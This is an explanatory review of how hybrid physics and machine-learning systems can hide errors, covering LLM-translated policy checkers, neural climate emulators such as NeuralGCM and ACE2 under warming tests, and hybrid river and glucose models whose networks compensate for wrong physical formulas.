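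The table also suggests that requiring translations to agree did more to reduce wrong approvals than the exact solver did. With a single translation, the share of approvals that were wrong was about the same as for a language model that read the document and voted. Requiring agreement lowered that share but nearly halved the number of correct answers approved. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably translate and judge better. An and colleagues warn that mechanically altered answers may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make.

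### A correct proof that nobody can be denied boarding

In an equation solver, A and b are part of the question. In the policy checker, the rules that the solver treats as given are themselves the output of a language model. One of the documents An and colleagues translated was Ryanair's refund policy. Early on, it contains a broad statement that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Exceptions come later in the document, and being denied boarding is one of them. The language model translated the two passages into separate rules:

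- If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, the passenger is not eligible for a refund.
- If the passenger was denied boarding, the passenger is eligible for a refund.

A question then described a passenger who was denied boarding on a flight that operated. The answer, that this passenger could have a refund, was correct, but the verdict was "impossible". The first rule makes the passenger ineligible and the second makes the passenger eligible, so the solver had proved that no such passenger can exist. The proof is correct for the translated rules, but its conclusion is false for Ryanair. Each rule translates its own passage fairly, and the only thing missing is an "unless" between them.

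The contradiction at least made the error visible. The system checks for contradictory premises before it looks for valid claims, because everything follows from a contradiction, including both "eligible" and "not eligible". If the language model had left out the second rule, there would have been no contradiction, and the solver would have approved a chatbot answer that refused the refund. Comparing three translations of the answer wouldn't catch the error either, since all three use the same faulty rules.

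Whether a translation error is dangerous depends on how the translation is used. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) uses one language model to translate another's informal proof steps into logic. The translator makes mistakes, such as writing the instruction "add one to x" as the equation x = x + 1, which no number satisfies. These mistakes waste time but don't make the result unsound, because the translated steps only guide the search for a proof about a program. In *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), an AI agent can safely propose any lemma because a verifier checks each one, but the verifier does not check the translations of the program and its intended behaviour, so errors there can be dangerous. The paper therefore calls the result "formal program reasoning" rather than end-to-end verification.

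The same problem occurs in mathematics. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), a study of test problems for the proof assistant Lean, includes a category of defect for formal statements that assert a different answer from the original solution. A system that proves such a statement has proved a different claim from the one the benchmark's users think it proved.

### Checking the translation itself

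The remaining safeguard is a person who reads the rules. For the Ryanair policy, An and colleagues used 62 test statements to compare the raw translation with one that people had spent several hours correcting. Before the corrections, the system approved 2 of 18 wrong statements and 11 of 44 correct ones. Afterwards, it approved none of the wrong ones and 20 of the correct ones. Only about a third of the tests were new to the correctors. Zero errors in 18 is also still compatible with a true rate of wrong approvals of up to about 15%.

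Some parts of the policy had no single correct translation. For example, it offers a refund if departure is delayed by at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether a passenger who flew anyway still qualifies, and only the airline can settle that. Translating the text several times can reveal such ambiguity when the versions disagree, as *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) found for medical devices. However, reading every rule gets harder as documents grow. One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

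Using the checker's feedback to rewrite rejected answers gives a faulty translation more chances to let a wrong answer through. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%, but the same checker provided both the feedback and the approvals. In a similar experiment on ConditionalQA, approvals rose from 10.5% to 23.6% after ten rounds. Two other automated judges rejected roughly a quarter and two fifths of the final approvals, respectively, though those judges also make mistakes.

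Even with a perfect translation into logic, what follows logically can differ from what a reader will understand. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that this leads checkers of this type to approve misleading claims. For example, if a policy entitles a passenger to a refund, then "you are entitled to a refund or a voucher" follows logically, but the passenger will reasonably expect to be offered a choice. Chan and colleagues propose having a language model review the claims the solver approves, because language models tend to draw the same unwarranted conclusions as human readers.

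## Climate simulation: a hybrid and a fully learned model outside their training range

There are no observations yet to check a simulated climate of 2100 against, and nobody can check it by computing a residual, as an equation solver can with a proposed answer. Researchers therefore want to know how a model behaves in conditions outside its training data, and many expect built-in physics to help.

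NeuralGCM and ACE2 allow a fairly direct comparison. NeuralGCM, from Google Research, computes large-scale air flow with equations and uses a neural network for everything else. ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, learns to simulate the whole atmosphere from data. The two reproduce the recent past about equally well. With a much warmer sea surface, NeuralGCM gave more plausible results than a version of ACE2, but so did another fully learned model.

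### Two models of the same atmosphere

A conventional climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes. Its dynamical core solves the equations for how air moves between them. Clouds, thunderstorms and turbulence are smaller than a box, so approximate formulas called parameterisations estimate their combined effect.

NeuralGCM keeps the core and replaces all the parameterisations with one network. The core is differentiable, so training can compute how a small change in the network's weights alters a forecast many steps later. NeuralGCM was trained to match ERA5, a reanalysis that reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a forecasting model.

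*ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network with 450 million parameters and no analytic core. The network takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. To simulate decades, it repeatedly uses its own output as the next input.

| | NeuralGCM | ACE2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equations in the model | Large-scale air flow | None |
| Grid spacing | 2.8 degrees | 1 degree |
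| Vertical detail | 32 levels | 8 layers |
| Training data | ERA5, 1979–2017 | ERA5, 1940–1995, 2011–2019 and 2021–2022 |
| Length of training forecasts | 6 hours to 5 days | 12 hours |
| Inputs from outside | Sea surface temperature, sea ice, sunlight | The same, plus carbon dioxide |
| Imposed by a correction | Average surface pressure | Mass of dry air, water budget |

Neither model simulates the ocean, and neither includes soil moisture. NeuralGCM also has no carbon dioxide input. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of eight AI climate models, gives a reason for leaving it out. Carbon dioxide rose steadily throughout the training period, so a network can use it to infer the date and memorise when particular El Niño events happened. A model without it can still learn some of the effects of greenhouse gases, because the sea surface warmed at the same time.

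### What the built-in laws guarantee

Surface pressure is the weight of the air above, so fixing its global average fixes the total mass of the atmosphere. NeuralGCM needs this correction because of its equations. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dynamical core, which solves them, drifts without it. ACE2's corrections hold the mass of dry air constant and make the water budget balance. Holding dry air constant is more exact, because the total mass rises slightly when water evaporates.

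Such a correction can restore the average pressure without fixing the difference between regions. Suppose two regions of equal size have true pressures of 1,000 and 990 hPa, an average of 995. A network predicts 1,010 and 984, an average of 997. Subtracting 2 from both predictions restores the correct average and gives 1,008 and 982, which changes the errors from 10 and 6 to 8 in each region. The pressure difference, which drives the wind, should be 10 hPa but is 26 both before and after the correction.

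The version of NeuralGCM in AIMIP also balances water in each column of air. The core computes rainfall minus evaporation, the network predicts evaporation, and the model adds the two to get rainfall. If the core gives 3 mm a day and the network predicts 4, rainfall is 7. If the real evaporation was 2, rainfall should have been 5. Rainfall and evaporation are then both 2 mm a day too high, but the budget still balances. If the sum is negative, the model sets rainfall to zero and adjusts evaporation to keep the budget balanced.

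Like the clipped correction, these laws hold for any weights and in any climate, apart from rounding, but they are narrow. NeuralGCM's grid has 8,192 columns of air, each with its own surface pressure, and the correction sets only their average. No theorem limits the error in temperature, wind or the pattern of rainfall. Proving such a limit would be hard because nobody has a precise specification of the correct climate of a warmer world. The evidence for everything except the conserved quantities comes from tests.

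### The recent past

The first head-to-head tests covered years that could be checked against ERA5. In *Benchmarking Atmospheric Circulation Variability in an AI Emulator*, Baxter, Pahlavan and colleagues (2025) ran each model 37 times, starting each run from the weather on a different day of 1980, at ten-day intervals. They compared the simulated winds for 1981–2014 with ERA5 and with physics-based models. All 74 runs were stable.

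Both models reproduced patterns lasting days to weeks, such as tropical waves and the interaction between mid-latitude storms and the jet stream. NeuralGCM matched the strength of that interaction better. Both failed on slower cycles. The wind high above the equator reverses direction in a cycle of about 28 months. ACE2's wind varied by about the right amount but without a regular rhythm. NeuralGCM tended to settle into either easterly or westerly winds, often depending on the wind at the start of the run. Neither model consistently showed the 150-day cycle in the southern winds.

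Baxter and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the two models on slow dynamics, where the equations might have been expected to help most. They suspect the training is the reason, because an error in a process that takes years barely affects a score based on forecasts of hours to days. Many physics-based models also get the 28-month cycle wrong.

Rucker and colleagues used 37 runs of each model to study regional trends over the same period. They counted a trend as captured if the ERA5 value fell within the middle 90% of a model's runs.

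| Trend, 1981–2014 | NeuralGCM | ACE2 | Physics-based models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster warming in the Arctic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warming high above the tropics | Yes | Yes | Too strong |
| Hottest day of the year, Western Europe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hottest day, US Midwest | Yes | No | Too strong |
| Hottest day, US Southwest | No | No | Yes |
| Drying, US Southwest | No | No, but closest | No |
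| Drying, southern South America | No | Yes | No |

ACE2 also matched how warming varied with height in the northern middle latitudes better than the other models did. Rucker and colleagues call this surprising, since NeuralGCM has a dynamical core. One explanation they offer is that a network attached to a core must both represent the missing processes and compensate for the core's errors, a problem that is clearer in river models. Another is that ACE2 receives carbon dioxide as an input and NeuralGCM does not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the equations.

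A later test favoured the hybrid, though not decisively. Damp soil cools the air for weeks and dry soil warms it, so unusual temperatures over land tend to persist. Zhang (2026), in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, measured this persistence as the correlation between temperature anomalies 20 to 30 days apart. To allow for differences between the models, Zhang divided the land value by the ocean value and compared the ratio with ERA5's. In summer, the hybrid NeuralGCM reproduced 97% of the ERA5 ratio and the fully learned ACE2 reproduced 54%. In winter, the two models were statistically indistinguishable. The summer difference was no longer significant when Zhang removed the long-term warming trend in a different way.

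NeuralGCM's good summer score doesn't mean that it represents soil. In ERA5, summer evaporation from land correlates weakly (0.043) with rain that fell two to four weeks earlier. NeuralGCM reproduced 19% of that correlation, and the ACE2 models reproduced 17–23% of the correlation in their training data. Zhang suggests that NeuralGCM's persistence may come from the lower atmosphere instead of the ground. A test of temperature alone would therefore not have revealed the missing process.

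Zhang also counted hot days, but only for ACE2. A version trained on ERA5 roughly matched the number in ERA5. SHiELD, a physics-based model, produces 1.2 to 3.2 times as many hot days as ERA5, and a version of ACE2 trained on its output reproduced that excess. An emulator's errors can therefore come from its training data, and a better network wouldn't remove those errors.

### A sea surface up to 4 degrees warmer

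A standard experiment for climate models raises the temperature of the whole sea surface by a fixed amount, usually 2 or 4 K (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius), and simulates the atmosphere above it. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) reports that NeuralGCM's temperature and wind responses to 1 and 2 K of warming were broadly consistent with those of a physics-based model. NeuralGCM's response to 4 K was very different, and its developers called that response probably unrealistic. They wrote that they did not expect the model to extrapolate beyond its training.

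Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, repeated the experiment with more runs, using a later version of NeuralGCM that also learned from satellite measurements of rain. They simulated 1979–2014 three times each at 2 K and 4 K of sea warming, and added sets of 20 one-year runs at each step from 1 to 4 K. Sea surface temperatures in most regions rarely vary by more than 2 K from year to year, so they treat 3 and 4 K as outside the training range. The table compares the 36-year runs with seven physics-based models at 4 K, with all numbers given per degree of sea warming.

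| Response | Physics-based models | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|
| Air near the surface | 1.05 K | 0.97 K (at 2 K), 0.75 K (at 4 K) |
| Global rainfall | 3.4% more | 4.2% more (at 2 K), 4.1% more (at 4 K) |
| Air high above the tropics | Warms about twice as much as the sea | Broadly similar |
| Northern jet stream | Moves 0.38° towards the pole | No significant shift |
| Southern jet stream | Moves 0.38° towards the pole | Moves 0.64° towards the equator |
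| Tropical circulation | Weakens | Does not weaken |
| Lower stratosphere over the tropics | Changes little | Cools strongly |

Chen and colleagues describe the global averages as closely matching the physics-based models, which is fair at 2 K but not at 4 K. At 4 K, NeuralGCM's air warms by about 3.0 K, more than a quarter less than the 4.2 K in the other models. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak warming to the lack of land feedbacks. In the one-year runs, the shortfall at 4 K was about 15%.

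### Crediting the equations and blaming the network

Chen and colleagues credit the dynamical core for NeuralGCM's successes. The model was trained only on data from 2001–2018, with no simulations of a warmer world, yet it reproduced the main features of the response in the lower atmosphere. Chen and colleagues report that *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models* (2025), which tested NeuralGCM, ACE2 and a third model, also emphasised the core's role in constraining NeuralGCM's response.

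This is a reasonable inference, but not an experimental result. Isolating the core's contribution would require switching off the network or swapping the core for another. As future work, Chen and colleagues propose running NeuralGCM with the network disabled to find the source of its errors in simulating storms.

They trace the failures to the learned part and its training:

- **Tropical circulation.** The learned treatment of rising moist air probably can't represent how it responds to conditions outside the training data.
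- **Sparse training at high altitude.** The training score covered only four levels in the stratosphere, so little there constrained the network.
- **Missing inputs.** Between 2001 and 2018, the sea surface warmed and the lower stratosphere cooled. Most of that cooling came from rising carbon dioxide and from ozone loss, and NeuralGCM receives neither as an input. The network seems to have learned that a warm sea goes with a cold stratosphere. In the experiment only the sea changes, so the cooling is spurious.

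The last error is a good example of masking, because the learned link gives the right answer as long as the two trends continue together. The link would therefore improve the model's scores in tests on historical weather.

Chen and colleagues traced the spurious cooling further by splitting the temperature change into direct heating and the effect of vertical motion. Most of the cooling came from air that rose too strongly over the tropics, since rising air expands and cools. Each step is physically consistent. The core calculates the consequences of whatever the network supplies and can't reject a bad input.

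### Eight models under one protocol

AIMIP removed several of the differences that complicate the earlier comparisons. With one partial exception, Henn and colleagues required every model to train only on ERA5 data for 1979–2014, without carbon dioxide as an input, and to simulate 1979–2024 five times. The last ten years served as a test. The teams also repeated the simulations with the sea 2 K and 4 K warmer, and a physics-based model, CM4, provided a reference at 4 K.

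NeuralGCM, a hybrid, and DLESyM, a fully learned model from the University of Washington and Nvidia, came closest to CM4. In both, the air over the sea warmed about as much as the water, and the land warmed more, as physical theory predicts. Two other learned models warmed but lacked the extra warming over land. The remaining three, including a version of ACE2, warmed too little over the sea and predicted that the land would cool, which Henn and colleagues call implausible.

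DLESyM's success may come partly from its input. The sea surface temperature map has gaps over land, which DLESyM fills with values interpolated from the surrounding sea. The experiment raised those filled values too, so they may have caused part of the land warming. Zhang therefore left DLESyM out of the study of land memory. Henn and colleagues doubt that gap-filling explains all the differences, because ACE2 and NeuralGCM handle the gaps similarly but gave opposite results over land. DLESyM was also the exception to the training rule, since its data ran to mid-2016.

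The AIMIP version of ACE2 underestimated the historical warming trend, which an earlier version had followed. Henn and colleagues think the likely reason is that the AIMIP version, unlike the earlier one, did not receive carbon dioxide as an input. Even with that input, the original ACE2 had limitations. Watt-Meyer and colleagues found that it reproduced the temperature trends of the past 80 years, but that its responses to changing sea temperature and carbon dioxide separately were "not entirely realistic". The two rose together in the historical record, so the record provides little evidence about the effect of each.

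*ACE2-SOM* (2024), a related model, failed more visibly. It connects a learned atmosphere to a very simple ocean and learns from simulations with different levels of carbon dioxide. According to the Eos article *A Step Toward AI Modeling of the Whole Earth System*, when researchers suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide, the sea surface warmed gradually, as it should, but the atmosphere jumped almost at once to the climate it should have reached much later. A model can therefore simulate the final state accurately but reach it in a physically impossible way.

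These results weakly support the claim that equations help in unfamiliar climates. The comparison includes only one hybrid family, and the learned models range from plausible to plainly wrong, so design choices other than the equations matter a great deal. The 4 K experiment also can't be checked against observations, so agreement with CM4 is only agreement with another model.

### Learned components in a shifted climate

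A network inside a simulator has an extra way to fail, because its output changes the input it receives at the next step. A small error that grew by 1% an hour would triple over five days, the longest forecast in NeuralGCM's training, and grow about 1,300-fold over 30 days. A 36-year run has more than 300,000 hourly steps. NeuralGCM stays stable over such runs with its pressure correction, but Chen and colleagues warn that strong warming may still make it unstable. Even a stable model can settle into the wrong climate.

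Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, tested accuracy under shifted conditions without the feedback loop. They used ClimSim, a dataset for training networks to replace the cloud-scale part of a climate model. They trained seven network designs on one season in one region and tested them on the other seasons, with 336 trained networks in all. Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so they measured

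error ratio = (error of a network trained on another season) / (error of one trained on the test season)

If a network trained on summer has an error of 6 in winter and a network trained on winter has an error of 4, the ratio is 1.5. The ratio rose systematically as the seasons became less alike, in every region and for every design. Some output variables were exceptions, with training on another season giving better results than training on the same one.

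To check whether a change of season is a good proxy for climate change, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues trained 200 small networks to predict rainfall. In three of four regions, the designs that performed better under a change of season also performed better when trained on data from 1979–1988 and tested on data from 2019–2025.

They then compared networks with a physical formula for the sunlight and heat radiation reaching the ground. The formula treats clear and cloudy skies separately and has only 38 adjustable numbers. It lost the least accuracy when the season changed, but it was the least accurate on the season it was fitted to. They also built a set of small networks that kept the formula's structure but learned the relationships from data. Each type of sky had its own networks, which received only the relevant inputs. This design was more robust than the other networks and more accurate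 than the formula, so physical knowledge about how to divide up the problem helped even without a physical equation.

### An ocean from 6,000 years ago

Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, trained a fully learned ocean model on about 290 years of a physics-based simulation of the pre-industrial climate. They then tested it with the winds, heat and sunlight from the same simulator's run for 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit was slightly different, which changed the strength and timing of the seasons. The simulator had also computed the ocean for that period, so they could compare the learned model's results with the simulator's.

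The test is deliberately mild. The pattern of conditions was new, but in any region at most 0.01% of the ancient temperature and salinity values lay outside the range of the training data, compared with up to 0.7% in a simulation where carbon dioxide doubles.

The network reproduced the large-scale pattern of change in the upper ocean and the changes in the seasons, but it underestimated their size. It also missed the slow changes in the deep ocean. When Subel and Zanna changed the winds, heat and sunlight one at a time, the separate responses added up almost exactly to the full response, so the network represented almost no interaction between the three effects.

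Ordinary measures of training progress did not reveal these weaknesses either. Subel and Zanna tested the network at different stages of training and found that a good match to the average pre-industrial climate did not guarantee a good response to the new climate. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) likewise finds that, for the atmosphere, lower errors in short forecasts do not guarantee a more accurate response to warming.

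## River flow prediction: a network that hid a wrong physical model

Rucker and colleagues suspected that NeuralGCM's network had to make up for errors in the equations around it. River models allow a direct test of that idea because they are small enough for researchers to add errors on purpose. In *To bucket or not to bucket?*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024) combined a neural network with each of three models of how water moves through a landscape, one of them deliberately absurd. The hybrid built on the absurd model still beat a sensible conventional model in 60% of British catchments.

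### Buckets with adjustable leaks

A conceptual river model treats a catchment, the land that drains into a river, as a set of buckets. Rain fills the buckets, evaporation empties them, and each one leaks into another bucket or into the river. The simplest bucket holds S millimetres of water and releases S/k millimetres a day, where k is a constant. With S = 100 and k = 50, it releases 2 mm. (Hydrologists express flow as a depth of water spread over the whole catchment.)

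The conventional model in the study, the Simple Hydrological Model (SHM), has five buckets: one for snow, one for soil and three that drain to the river at different speeds. Eight parameters control the flows between them. Normally a modeller fits the parameters to past records of the river and then keeps them fixed. In the hybrid, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which keeps an internal memory as it processes a sequence, sets new values for all eight parameters every day. Its inputs are rainfall, temperature, potential evaporation and 22 fixed facts about the catchment. The LSTM is trained only to match the measured river flow.

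Acuña Espinoza and colleagues then tried two worse structures in place of SHM. One was a single bucket. The other, called NonSense, sends all rain through the slowest groundwater bucket first, then through a faster one, and finally into the soil. They used data from 669 British catchments, training on 1980–1997 and testing on 1998–2008.

The score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which is 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared differences between the observed flows and their average. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average flow scores 0. If the flows are 2, 4 and 6 and the model predicts 3, 4 and 5, the NSE is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The table gives the score for the median catchment.

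| Structure | Fixed parameters | Parameters set daily by the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| NonSense | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| No buckets (LSTM alone) | – | 0.87 |

With fixed parameters, the scores rank the structures as a hydrologist would. With the network attached, the single bucket scores higher than SHM, and NonSense scores within 0.04 of SHM. Anyone who used the hybrid scores to decide how British catchments work would pick the wrong model. The pattern was the same in 60 catchments with little human interference, where the hybrids scored 0.87 (SHM), 0.88 (single bucket) and 0.82 (NonSense).

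The single bucket shows how little the formula restricts the network. Its k could range from 1 to 500, so a bucket holding 100 mm can release anything from 0.2 to 100 mm on a given day. To match a river flow of 10 mm, the network only has to choose k = 10. The bucket conserves water, but a second parameter scales the evaporation, so the total that reaches the river is adjustable too. NonSense also conserves water, so all three hybrids should pass a conservation test such as the mass probes in *HydroTuring* (2026), a benchmark for hydrologic models.

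Conserving water did expose one kind of fault that the LSTM's good scores hid. The SHM hybrid scored below zero in 44 catchments, against 3 for the LSTM alone, and 37 of those 44 were also the worst catchments for SHM with fixed parameters. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues suspect bad input data. If the rain records show less water than the river carries, a model that conserves water can't match the river, while a plain LSTM can predict more water than the records show.

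### Could other checks tell the versions apart?

The usual argument for a hybrid is that its internal quantities have physical meaning. The soil bucket, for example, should track soil moisture even though the network is never trained on soil data. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared the bucket's water content with soil moisture in ERA5-Land, the land version of the ERA5 reanalysis. The median correlation was 0.86 for the SHM hybrid, 0.82 for the single bucket and 0.85 for NonSense, so the SHM hybrid's high correlation is weak evidence that its internal quantities are meaningful.

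Soil moisture depends heavily on recent rain and evaporation, and every version receives both as inputs. The comparison also rescaled each series to run from 0 to 1, so it ignored the absolute amount of water in the soil. The plain LSTM did even better. Other researchers had trained a simple model, called a probe, to estimate soil moisture from the LSTM's memory, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.90.

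A second check is to see how much the parameters change over time. If the buckets described a catchment perfectly, the best parameters would be constant, so large changes suggest that the network is correcting something. In one catchment, the parameters rose and fell with the seasons, which is plausible. In another, where the network had raised the score from 0.73 to 0.90, most of them fluctuated rapidly.

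*When physics gets in the way* (Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) measures this by calculating the entropy of the LSTM's internal values over time, which is low when the values barely vary and high when they range widely. The first test used artificial rivers generated by a known one-bucket formula. When the network was given the correct formula, it kept the parameters almost fixed and recovered their true values, but with wrong formulas it changed them constantly. All the versions fitted the flow almost perfectly, so only the entropy distinguished them.

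On the real British data the measure broke down. Lower values mean less activity, and the medians were:

- −151 for the LSTM alone
- −128 for the NonSense hybrid
- −113 for the SHM hybrid
- −111 for the single-bucket hybrid

NonSense was the best of the three physical models by this measure. In 91% of catchments, the LSTM was least active with no buckets.

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues worked out why by examining one catchment in detail. A full soil bucket passes any extra water straight on. The network kept changing the bucket's capacity to match its contents, so the bucket was always full and had no effect. Its capacity was 399 mm with fixed parameters and averaged 84 mm under the network's control. The three buckets in the wrong order now behaved like one bucket with a delay. SHM was harder to adapt into a useful model, so the network had to do more to compensate. In the same catchment,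 the SHM hybrid also stopped using its groundwater bucket, and the predicted flow showed no sign of any of these changes.

### Why the output can't reveal the error

Suppose the truth is y = 3x, and a hybrid predicts

y = ax + n(x)

where ax is the physical formula and n is a network. With a = 3 and n(x) = 0, the fit is perfect. With a = 1 and n(x) = 2x, it is equally perfect, and so is a = −5 with n(x) = 8x. The physical coefficient is wrong in two of these three models, but all three give the same y for every x. No test on y can find the error, however many data points it uses. Statisticians call such a coefficient non-identifiable.

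A formal proof about y has the same limitation, because a proof that y stays between 0 and 30 for x between 0 and 10 holds for all three. Image classifiers built with logical rules have a similar problem, in which they get correct labels from wrong concepts.

The error can appear outside the training range, because real networks rarely continue a straight line indefinitely. Suppose the model with a = 1 is trained on x from 0 to 1, and its network outputs 2x in that range but stays at 2 for larger x. At x = 3 this model gives 3 + 2 = 5, while the model with a = 3 gives the correct 9. This is the best reason to expect a hybrid with sound physics to extrapolate better, and floods can test that expectation.

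### Floods larger than any in training

In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) estimated the five-year flood for each of 531 catchments in the United States. This is the flow that the river's annual peak exceeds once every five years on average. They trained only on years when the flow stayed below that level and tested on years when it went above.

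The hybrid, more elaborate than the British one, used an LSTM to control sixteen parallel copies of HBV, a standard bucket model. Only two parameters in each copy changed from day to day. Over the whole test period, the median NSE was 0.75 for the LSTM alone, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for a single HBV with fixed parameters.

The LSTM predicted flood peaks slightly more accurately than the hybrid up to the 25-year flood. Beyond that, the gap between them was smaller than the variation from retraining either one with a different random start. For floods rarer than one in a hundred years, the typical error of every model was close to 60%, so none of them would be much use for predicting such a flood from this training data.

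The models failed for different reasons. An LSTM's prediction is a constant plus a weighted sum of internal values between −1 and 1, so it can't exceed the constant plus the sum of the weights' absolute values. With a constant of 2 and weights of 3 and −4, the ceiling is 9, whatever the rainfall. The trained LSTM's ceiling was 83.9 mm a day, and the highest flow it predicted was 78.9. In a cluster of wet catchments in the Pacific Northwest, seven of the ten with the largest errors had floods above that ceiling.

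This is a very simple case of bound propagation, and anyone with the weights can use it to find the flaw before a flood occurs. Training on all the available data would raise the limit on predicted flow but not remove it, which matters to an engineer designing for a thousand-year flood.

The hybrid has no upper limit on the flow it can predict, and it did produce higher peaks than the LSTM, but it still underestimated the largest floods. In two of the four events that Acuña Espinoza and colleagues examined, enough rain had fallen, but HBV has no direct path from rain to river and spread the water out over time. The parameter that might have compensated had already reached the limit of its permitted range. In the other two events, both in Oregon, the recorded rain was less than the water in the river. Either the rain data were too low or old snow was melting in a way that HBV's snow formula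 missed, and a model that conserves water cannot correct for either problem.

So the physics gave a small advantage at the extreme end but made predictions somewhat less accurate elsewhere, particularly in dry regions, where HBV's assumptions about runoff fit badly. Advocates of hybrids usually claim a much larger benefit.

### Glucose models that get the direction wrong

A wrong split between formula and network does more harm when people use the model to choose an action. Zou, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid² Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response*, used 143 exercise sessions from 78 people with type 1 diabetes to predict blood sugar in the 30 minutes after exercise. They started from an established simulator of insulin and glucose and replaced more and more of it with networks. These hybrids generally predicted better than either the simulator or purely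 learned models.

Zou and colleagues then tested whether each model could identify which of three actions, such as eating 0, 50 or 100 grams of carbohydrate, would raise average glucose the most. Random guessing is wrong two times in three, and most of the hybrid and purely learned models did no better, within statistical error. One hybrid kept the simulator's map of which quantities affect which but learned all the effects from data. In a published example, it predicted that eating carbohydrate lowers blood sugar.

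The cause is that people with diabetes usually take insulin when they eat. Zou and colleagues reproduced the problem with an artificial system in which one input, x₁, raises the output and another, x₂, lowers it:

dy/dt = −y + x₁ − x₂

In the data, x₂ was almost exactly 1.5 times x₁, so x₁ − x₂ was about −0.5x₁. The formula −2x₁ + x₂ also gives about −0.5x₁, but both effects have the wrong sign. The two formulas predict equally well as long as the inputs keep this ratio. Their predictions differ when somebody eats without taking insulin or takes insulin without eating, and a wrong prediction in the second case can be life-threatening.

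Training can also make a hybrid model ignore its physical formula altogether. *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes* (Meir, Linial and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a well-known difficulty. Holding the model to an imperfect formula often increases the training error, so optimisation can lead it to rely on the network alone.

### Remedies and their costs

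The training loss can penalise the learned part, n, with a term that grows with its size. In the toy example, the smallest possible n is zero, so the penalty correctly selects a = 3. It works less well when the formula is incomplete. If the truth is y = 3x + x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smallest correction goes with a = 3.75. The coefficient is 25% too high because it absorbs the part of the missing x² term that a straight line can fit. A strong penalty also stops the network from fully correcting the formula, which reduces accuracy.

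The equivalent in river models is to let fewer parameters vary. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues tried this with SHM, letting only one of its eight parameters vary. The resulting model scored slightly above the fixed model and well below the full hybrid, and its LSTM was more active than before.

One approach is to fit the physical part first, then freeze it. Zou and colleagues did this for one hybrid, training the simulator part for 100 passes through the data and the correction for 50 more, so that the correction could learn only what was left over. Meir and colleagues go further by simulating data from the formula with known parameters, training a network to recover those parameters, and freezing it before they train any correction network on real data. They report that their hybrids beat purely learned and purely mechanistic models on a pendulum and on doses of the anaesthetic propofol,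 especially outside the training conditions.

Freezing has the same weakness as the penalty, since fitting y = ax first to the curved example also gives a = 3.75. Meir and colleagues' pendulum is another example. Their data come from a swinging rod, but their formula is for a weight at a single point. By their equations, a thin rod 1 m long with a mass of 1 kg moves exactly like a 0.75 kg weight 0.67 m from the pivot. The formula therefore fits perfectly with the wrong mass and the wrong centre of gravity, which is actually 0.5 m from the pivot.

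Zou and colleagues constrained the direction of effects by adding a second term to the loss, which penalises the model for picking the wrong action from a set that experts have ranked. With a moderate weight on this term, the hybrids made far fewer ranking errors and predicted glucose as well as before. The training and test questions were mostly of the same kinds, so much of the improvement shows that the models learned what they were trained to do. In a harder test, the models were trained on insulin and carbohydrate separately and then asked about combinations, and most improved there too.

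The method needs someone who knows the right ranking. When Zou and colleagues deliberately mislabelled up to 20% of the rankings, the benefit shrank, though giving the term some weight was still better than giving it none. A ranking also doesn't specify the size of each effect, so a model could put three insulin doses in the right order and still be wrong by a factor of ten about what each one does.

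The soil moisture results show that a useful check of a model's internal quantities must measure one that the competing structures predict differently, because a quantity that follows directly from the inputs will look right in almost any model. Such data may be expensive or may not exist. An easier check is to train the hybrid several times and see whether the physical parameters agree, though agreement would not prove that they are right, as the pendulum example shows. Samadi and Schuppert propose a related measure, the spread of the values that are plausible under the learned part. In their small classification study, models with a wider spread had less consistent test accuracy.

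**Improving the formula until it doesn't need a daily correction** takes the most work, and until recently the results were poor. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (Xia, 2026) starts with a simple bucket model and uses AI agents to help find and repair its errors one at a time, allowing only changes that obey physical rules such as conservation of water. The resulting model has 14 internal states and, for each catchment, 35 parameters that stay fixed from day to day. The table compares its median NSE with that of two types of LSTM that receive the same inputs.

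| Region | Xia's model | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0.863 | 0.869 and 0.862 |
| United States | 0.765 | 0.751 and 0.754 |
| Australia | 0.778 | 0.762 and 0.753 |

The Australian row is the most convincing because Xia developed the model without using those catchments. Averaging three LSTMs still gives slightly better predictions than averaging several copies of Xia's model, by 0.003 to 0.012. Fixed parameters can't cancel out a bucket on one day and restore it the next, as the LSTM did with NonSense. But with 35 of them, one error can easily offset another, and a good score for river flow can't rule that out.

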